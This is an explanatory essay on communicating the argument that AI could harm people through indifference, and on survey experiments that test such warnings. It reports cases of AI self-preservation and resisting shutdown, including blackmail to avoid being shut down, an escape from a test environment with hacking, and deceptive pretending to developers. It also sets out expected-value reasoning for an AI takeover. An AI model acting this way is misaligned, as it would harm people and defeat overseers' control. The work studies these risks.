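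### "It has no feelings, so it wants nothing"

Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any passion for chess. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a rising human player who suddenly lost all enjoyment and ambition would play much worse, but Deep Blue never relied on either to choose its moves. They compare expecting an AI to fail because it lacks these feelings to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

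It may help to avoid the word "want" and say that an AI could keep choosing actions that lead to more paperclips. Bostrom gives an example of people acting for a purpose without feeling an urge to act. People fill in their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. They do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

But chess is a closed game with a fixed way to win, so Deep Blue can't show that a machine could pursue a goal in the outside world for years without anything like emotion. A listener might also agree that an AI has no feelings and still imagine a cold, resentful person. Yudkowsky describes something similar in a 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. People read stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, but when they answered questions about the stories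 or retold them, they tended to give Uncomp human limitations.

### "Something so clever would know better"

The reply to this expectation is that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. By the same reasoning, Häggström's paperclip maker would keep its goal even if it understood exactly what people value. The dispute over orthogonality is about whether intelligence and goals can be independent in this way.

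The pill example has exceptions, which Bostrom and Omohundro both discuss. An AI that needs partners might adopt keeping its promises as a goal and let others verify the change, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Cleverness could then make the AI more trustworthy. But Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that, to deter attacks, an agent might give itself a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off. An AI that started out indifferent could therefore deliberately make itself vengeful, and so more dangerous.

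People who expect a clever AI to be kind may still fear its power, as the danger ratings in several of Myers and Everett's studies suggest.

### "Why would it hate us?"

An AI could harm people without hating them, just as a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat kills the frogs without having anything against them. Someone who assumes that harm requires hatred may accept every premise of the argument and still miss the conclusion. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares considers whether an indifferent AI might let people live because it had no reason to go out of its way to kill them. He answers that living things contain a lot of energy that an AI could use, which is also why animals eat plants and each other. Bostrom adds that people could threaten an AI's plans, for example by trying to change its goals.

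But an AI that could gain something by harming people might still decide against it because it would lose or risk too much. Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it cooperates with people, 1,100 if it takes over, and none if it tries to take over and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 91% (1,000 / 1,100). If a successful takeover would bring a million paperclips, any chance above 0.1% is enough. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much more an AI could get by taking over. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to assume that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by taking over.

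An AI with a modest goal isn't necessarily safe either. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources forever to recheck the count. But Bostrom says it would do this only if gathering the resources had no relevant downside, so even a small penalty for taking them might stop it.

Another weakness is that an AI might give up very little by sparing humanity. The earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could build solar collectors in space might leave the planet alone if it cared about people even slightly. An AI that gave people no weight at all would have no reason to give up even that much. This reply depends on a stronger version of premise 2, in which training leaves the AI with no concern for people, rather than just too little.

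### Does the argument project human drives onto machines?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, because being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that humans evolved a drive to dominate others because their ancestors, as social primates, gained from doing so. AI has no such evolutionary history, so they see no reason for it to develop a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

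This is a good objection to anyone who expects AI to be hostile because ambitious people are, but a poor one to the argument from indifference, which requires goals but no drive to dominate. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains in a single sentence why the chess robot would resist shutdown. Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object.

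The critics have a stronger case against the language. Bostrom concedes that Omohundro's term "AI drives" wrongly suggests an urge that the AI feels. Omohundro also said that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A sociopath is still a person, and many listeners will think of a murderer in a film. One can test whether an explanation relies on human emotions by replacing every "wants" with "picks the option that leads to the most". If the reasoning still works, it doesn't rely on them. The chess robot example passes this test, but the claim that AI will resent taking orders fails it.

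Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions of this kind in academic work on existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers from a September 2024 search of two databases and concluded that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", which is the sort of projection that Zador and LeCun criticise.

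The review shows less about the argument from indifference than that conclusion suggests. Bareis and colleagues also treat comparisons of AI with human performance, such as the Turing test, as anthropomorphic, but a paper can make such comparisons without attributing human motives to AI. They don't report how many of the 81 papers attribute human motives to AI. Their search also excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place.

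Their more damaging criticism of premise 4 is their finding that almost none of the papers considered the chips, data centres, money and politics on which AI depends. An AI that resists shutdown still needs electricity, and people control the power stations. Anyone who defends premise 4 should explain how the AI would get around this, perhaps by persuading or paying people to help it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people also make the opposite mistake from anthropomorphism. They call it *mechanomorphism*, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, such as a runaway lawnmower that destroys things blindly. They argue that *The Matrix* combines both mistakes. Its machines are cold and logical, as people expect machines to be, yet human emotion disgusts them, and disgust is itself an emotion. On this account, both mistakes assume that a mind must work like a human one or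 not work at all.

Avoiding both mistakes doesn't show that AI will be indifferent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this depends on how developers make AI and how it behaves, and not all of the recent evidence on those questions supports them.

### Could AI learn human motives from human text?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that AI assistants are more humanlike than their hardware would suggest because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. To predict what a character in a story will do next, it has to model that character's beliefs and desires. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the assistant in human terms, much as readers do about a character in a novel.

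When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. The explanation is that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person. When the user's prompts in training explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become malicious, because it was just following instructions.

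If they are right, some AI could end up hostile in a recognisably human way. Telling people that machines can't hate would then be risky, because a model might act out hatred whether or not it felt any. But a model could equally take on a kind character. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the usual example of an indifferent AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think Claude took this from stories about dangerous AI, which suggests that a model can play an indifferent AI as a character too.

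Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, says that humanlike behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. In an essay that January, quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the assumption that AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and says that models inherit many humanlike motivations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that the same essay also warns of imminent risks. These claims about humanlike behaviour come from people at a company that sells AI assistants, though the experiments on insecure code don't rely on Anthropic's claims.

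In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data makes AI more likely to care about human concepts but say that this "doesn't help much". A million monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce it. In their view, an AI is similarly unlikely to care about people in exactly the right way. For example, an AI that valued human approval might replace people with something easier to please.

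Carlsmith questions whether an AI needs to have exactly the right values. Perfect values might be necessary for an AI that ruled the universe, but an assistant that people can correct only needs to behave safely in the situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone alters the picture to fool them, but usually work well enough on new pictures. Carlsmith also notes that, by December 2025, no model seemed to have reasoned that its values were alien to humanity's and that it should therefore take over.

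Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI has some alien motives, and thinks people should be frightened of building minds they understand so poorly. One of his examples is an OpenAI model that kept using phrases such as "disclaim marinade" in its private reasoning about whether to cheat.

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour. The network may only simulate the character, in which case the character's motives are the ones that matter. Or the network may have goals of its own and play the character because doing so is useful. People could then talk to a kind assistant for years while the underlying system was indifferent to them. Until someone settles this, anyone explaining premise 2 should say only that AI *may* not care about people.

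### Choosing an analogy

Analogies make the argument easier to follow, but they aren't evidence, and they can suggest a motive the speaker didn't intend. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die*, a University of Texas critique, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for often resorting to fairy tales, parables and science fiction, though it calls most of these plausible on the surface. The motives in this table are inferred from the content of each analogy.

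| Analogy | Motive it suggests | Where it helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants on a building site | Indifferent | Harm without hatred | Ants don't design or train builders |
| Human evolution as a kind of training | Indifferent to what the training rewarded | Premise 2 | Nobody checked the results along the way |
| Selective breeding | Often benevolent, as in dogs | Objections to premise 2 | Breeders are cleverer than their animals |
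| A corporation that seeks profit | Indifferent, or greedy | Premises 1 and 3 | People run it and can change its aims |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Indifferent | Premises 1 and 3 | Real chess programs don't resist shutdown |

The ant analogy illustrates indifference most clearly. In Stephen Hawking's version, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without being an "evil ant-hater". A dam is a better setting than a kitchen, because people who find ants in their kitchen often want them dead. But the analogy assumes premise 4, since ants have no chance against a dam, and it doesn't explain why an AI wouldn't care about people.

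Evolution can serve as two different analogies for AI. Yudkowsky uses natural selection as an example of a powerful process that is neither friendly nor hateful but still doesn't leave living things alone. Natural selection has no mind, so this analogy may suggest an AI with no goals. The other analogy compares evolution to AI training. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but they developed other desires and invented contraception. Similarly, an AI might not end up caring about what its developers rewarded.

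*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because a breeder looks at each generation and keeps the animals that suit a purpose. Carlsmith also points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become their goal, whereas language models already have concepts of good and bad. Developers can also test how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and nothing comparable happened in human evolution. Breeding is probably the fairer analogy for current training, but it could make people too confident, because a model, unlike a dog, might work out what its developers hope to see and pretend.

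Corporations are a useful example for listeners who dislike science fiction. Bareis and colleagues quote Leggett's description of the market economy as a machine with "the single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital". A company can poison a river even if nobody who works there wants the fish to die. But many people already think that AI companies want more power for themselves, so listeners may conclude that the danger comes from greedy owners rather than from the AI itself.

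For someone who asks why AI would hate people, a short explanation might be:

> An AI could harm people without having anything against them. Companies are building AI that works towards goals, and they can't yet be sure that it also cares about people. Most goals are easier to reach with more computers and electricity, and hard to reach after being switched off. So a very capable AI might take things that people need, or stop them from interfering. This might not happen if training works well enough, or if taking over turns out to be too difficult.

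From the final sentence, the listener learns which premises are most open to doubt. If the listener objects that a machine can't have goals, the chess robot is a better next example than the ants, because the ant analogy assumes a builder who already has a plan.

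## How to test whether a warning changes what people expect

A warning that an AI could harm people without having anything against them might leave readers more frightened, better informed, both or neither. Several groups have tested warnings about AI since 2024, but they mostly measured how likely or serious people think the danger is. None compared a warning about malice with one about indifference.

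### Human-like wording and frightening content

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" argue that they mislead the public about AI. If so, such phrases might also lead people to expect AI to have human motives. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this wording changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US adults with no background in computer science, who answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. One group read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Another group read the same articles with mechanical wording, which said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read human-like or mechanical versions of articles about recommendation systems, the software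 that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame for harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether humans will lose control of AI. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as probable if wording made no difference as if it did.

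To calculate these Bayes factors, the researchers assumed that a real effect would typically be about half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed a quarter of a point instead, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems, and the rest became inconclusive. A large effect of wording is therefore unlikely, at least after one reading session, but the study can't rule out a small one. The edited phrases were also mostly about thinking and deciding, not about wanting to hurt anyone.

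A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about the dangers of AI, taken from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales.

| Outcome | Four groups with neutral articles | Group with articles on danger | Bayes factor for a change in the danger group |
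|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 | 147,324 |
| Safety testing works | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 | 0.68 (inconclusive) |

Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, which probably explains why people who read about dangerous AI seemed slightly less worried about losing control of it afterward. The first set included the mild claim that people may rely too much on AI, and the second the stronger claim that people may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read about danger, so the articles may have increased fear of losing control. However, the researchers tested the danger group's change against zero, not against the other groups' changes. The questions about safety testing also differed, and on those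 the neutral groups became more confident. The danger group's confidence fell by 0.32 points, which is a fall of about 0.5 points relative to the neutral groups. Giving a random half of each group the two sets of questions in reverse order would have removed the problem of differing questions.

Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after reading about danger, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, and their appendix treats values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 73% confident that the change was real. Unless the figure is a misprint, the study doesn't establish that reading about danger makes people describe AI in more human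 terms.

### How far a warning moves people's estimates

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans, which the research group AI Impacts ran in four rounds in 2024. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate.

When the arguments came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed to the different results. The rise in the main round is also uncertain. If about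 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Asking people how convincing a warning is, then, is a poor way to measure whether it changed their minds. People also changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. A study needs a group that answers twice without reading a warning in between, to show how much answers change without one.

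A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a larger rise. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the extinction threat described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched surveys from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. The group's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

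| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if both directions were equally likely. That ratio is high partly because it uses the tendency that best fits the data. Giving every possible tendency equal weight beforehand would produce a Bayes factor of about 590, which is still strong evidence of a rise. For the experts, the same change would reduce the reported ratio of 4 to a Bayes factor of about 1.3, so the two people who moved down are very weak evidence of a downward tendency.

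The cause of the rise is less clear. The event had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. One of the study's two authors gave the talk and the other moderated. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started from an average of about 50%, compared with 24% in the AI Impacts polls. Nobody surveyed the attendees again later.

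Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin raised counterarguments. Soares was there to answer them, whereas the people AI Impacts polled read counterarguments without replies. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response to each one. A researcher could test whether replies matter by randomly giving people the argument alone, the argument with an objection, or the argument with an objection and a reply. If the reply restores the rise, people were weighing reasons. If estimates fall whenever an objection appears, with or without a reply, people may take any objection as a sign that the argument is weak.

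### Fear, priorities and action

Some critics think that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned each participant to see either no headlines or five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risk, immediate harms or benefits.

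Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence that they distract from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

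People can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited front-page space and governments have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions that decide on funding and regulation.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 in October 2025. They asked which message in each set would do most, and which least, to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth out of six themes.

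A forced choice always puts something last, so this ranking doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. It also measures what people think would make them act, which may differ from what they believe or would do. The researchers work in advocacy, communications and policy, and they argue for campaigns about everyday harms. To explain the ranking, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Another possibility is that people don't see why an AI would kill them. If so, a message that explains the AI's motive should score higher than one that mentions only extinction.

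Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can make a warning more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

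Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole change. The August groups brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Mentioning these films also doesn't show which motive people had in mind, because Skynet in *The Terminator* tries to exterminate humanity, while HAL in *2001* kills astronauts who threaten its mission. A moderator could have found out by asking what the OpenAI model was trying to do.

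In the July groups, according to Engagious, people backed six proposed policies for regulation whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Experiments on other subjects also suggest that researchers should measure concern and policy support separately. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it raised support for the relevant policies by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

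### How close these tests came to comparing motives

The articles on danger that Hou and colleagues used suggest several motives. One describes AI that seeks power as a means to an end, which fits indifference. Another describes a model that threatens to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancels its shutdown, which some readers might take for spite. In the third, Hinton worries about "bad actors" who misuse AI. Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants what motives they expected AI to have. Even if they had, they couldn't have shown which article changed the answers.

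AI Impacts compared different reasons for concern and found that arguments about human activity getting out of hand, for example through dangerous tools or rapid change, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species. This comparison separates human causes from machine causes, but not hostile machines from indifferent ones. The main round had about 45 people per argument, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

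Field came closer by measuring 111 experts' beliefs about goals before and after they each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. The survey asked about tools without goals and about drives for self-preservation. The answers can show whether a text persuades people that AI will have goals, but not whether they expect those goals to be hostile. Each text also had at most 28 readers, so a comparison between two texts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.75 standard deviations.

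### An experiment that varies only the motive

To compare malice with indifference, a researcher could give everyone the same harm with the same probability and change only the AI's reason for causing it. Three groups would read a warning that begins:

> Imagine that researchers see a 5% chance that, by 2050, an AI that runs a country's battery factories will poison the drinking water and 40,000 people will die before engineers shut the AI down for good.

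The next two sentences would depend on the group.

| Group | Rest of the text |
|---|---|
| Indifference | The AI does this because dumping waste in rivers is the cheapest way to make batteries. What happens to people does not matter to it. |
| Malice | The AI does this because it has come to want people dead. Dumping waste in rivers does not help it to make batteries. |
| No stated motive | The AI does this by dumping waste from the factories in rivers. The poison reaches most homes within a few hours. |
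| Unrelated | (The whole text is about a new railway.) |

People who read the version of the warning that gives no motive would show what people assume when nobody tells them why an AI did harm. People who read the railway text would show how much answers change only because people take a survey. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a similar pair of controls, one on the same subject and one on an unrelated one.

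The word "imagine" makes the text less realistic, but it avoids leaving people with a false forecast for a month. The story includes a permanent shutdown because readers might otherwise assume that a hostile AI would strike again, which would make the danger larger in the malice version. Some may still think malice makes the event more likely, so the survey should ask how likely they think it is. The results could also depend on the details of a single story, so the researcher could write two more, about a power cut and a failed harvest, and use all three equally often in each warning group.

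Participants would take three surveys. The first, a week before the reading, would measure how threatening they find AI, so that nobody has to answer the same questions twice in one sitting. The second would come straight after the reading, and the third four weeks later without showing the text again. The second survey would leave any mention of malice until after the open question:

1. Perceived threat from AI in general.
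2. Support for specific policies, from 0 to 100.
3. In the person's own words, why a very advanced AI might harm people, if it did.
4. The four statements about expected motive (a tool without aims, an AI that tries to help, one to which people don't matter, and one that wants to harm or rule them), in random order.
5. For the warning groups, why the AI in the text poisoned the water, with "the text didn't say" as an option.

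The policies should have a drawback, such as delaying useful AI products by a year for safety tests, because people agree too readily with proposals that have none. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could not rise much.

The fifth question measures comprehension, but the researcher shouldn't discard people who get it wrong. Hou and colleagues excluded people who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. They kept 175 of the 200 people given the human-like version of the articles on language models, and 162 of the 200 given the mechanical version. Exclusions like these can introduce differences between randomly assigned groups. If indifference is harder to understand than malice, discarding confused readers would also hide that result.

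The third survey should repeat the same questions, including the one about why the AI poisoned the water, because some people may understand the text about indifference at first but later remember an AI that hated people. Similarly, people who read stories about the supercomputer Uncomp gave it human limitations when they retold the stories.

### How many people the experiment needs

For a comparison between two group averages, the number of people needed in each group is:

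n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*. For a *d* of 0.2, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392. For a *d* of 0.3, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or 175 after rounding up.

It is safer to assume the smaller effect. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested moved opinion by about a quarter of a point, which would be a *d* of roughly 0.25 if answers had a standard deviation of one point. But Hoes and Gilardi compared a warning with no warning, and the effects of two warnings that differ by only two sentences will probably be more similar. Hou's team changed the wording across several pages and found no clear effect.

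If a quarter of participants drop out before the third survey, each group must start with 523 people (392 / 0.75), or 2,092 across the four groups. If the effect halves to 0.1 within a month, the third survey needs 1,568 people per group.

Surveying people before the reading reduces these numbers because it accounts for some of the differences between them. If threat scores before and after the reading correlate at 0.6, the researcher needs only 64% as many people (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), or 251 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,004 per group for an effect of 0.1.

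Expected motive needs a different sample-size calculation because the result is a percentage. Suppose 20% of one group and 30% of another expect hostile AI. Detecting that difference takes 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1², or about 290 people per group, so groups of 392 are large enough.

A study can fail to find a difference without showing that there is none. If two averages really are equal, a researcher needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers can also use a Bayes factor to weigh the evidence for no difference.

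### Which results would favour which hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Malice frightens people more than indifference does | The malice group finds AI more threatening than the indifference group |
| People react to the harm, whatever the motive | The two groups' threat scores differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, although most people can name the motive they read about |
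| People turn indifference into malice | More of the indifference group than the railway group expects hostile AI, or many in the indifference group remember malice a month later |
| Malice sounds like science fiction | The malice group thinks the event less likely than the group given no motive does, and more of its members expect AI to have no goals |
| People overlook indifference until someone explains it | More of the indifference group than of the group given no motive expects indifferent AI, and the gap remains a month later |

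Several of these hypotheses could be true at once. For example, an explanation of indifference might teach people something they hadn't considered and still frighten them less than a story about hatred. For the second hypothesis, it matters that people can name the motive, because otherwise similar threat scores may only mean that they skimmed the text.

The answers people write in their own words would help interpret the other results. If most people who read a warning that gives no motive write that the AI wanted revenge, the warning works as one about malice. If most write that someone programmed the AI badly, the warning may do little to make them expect an AI with goals of its own.

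The researcher should name one main comparison in advance, such as the difference in perceived threat between the malice and indifference groups right after the reading. Otherwise, five hypotheses, several outcomes and two surveys after the reading would give the researcher dozens of chances to find a significant result by luck. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across their three experiments, and several effects that first looked significant were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

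### Persuading people and informing them

Most of these tests measured only whether a warning persuaded people, meaning that it moved them in the direction the speaker wanted. A warning informs people if it helps them understand the reasons for it better, even if they end up less worried. Kestin and Soares also found that attendees' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and they interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But a good speaker can make people more confident without making them better informed, and the survey didn't ask attendees to explain why an AI might kill anyone.

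A better test of understanding is whether people can apply the argument to a new situation. After the comprehension question, researchers could ask what the AI in the text would do if it found a way to make batteries that was slightly cheaper and poisoned nobody. Readers who understood that the AI is indifferent should say it would switch. Those who read about malice should expect it to keep poisoning the water. Someone in the indifference group who also expects more poisoning has learned that AI is dangerous but not that the danger comes from indifference.

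Better-informed people may give lower estimates. People in the AI Impacts polls put the risk at 24% on average, and the argument that was least effective at raising estimates cited experts who thought extinction had a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A commenter on the post suggested that some readers moved towards that number. That would be a sensible response for someone who trusts the experts, though a campaigner would count it as a failure. The 5% in the experimental text could have the same effect and make all three warning groups less worried than the railway group. It wouldn't bias the comparison between malice and indifference, because both texts contain it.

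If the malice text increased support for regulation more than the indifference text did, campaigners would have a reason to use it, even though most researchers who warn about AI expect indifference. But that support might fall once people heard the objection that machines have no feelings and therefore can't hate anyone. To test this, the researcher could show everyone the objection at the end of the final survey, then measure perceived threat and policy support again. If people in the malice group had relied on the idea of hatred, their concern should fall more than the indifference group's.
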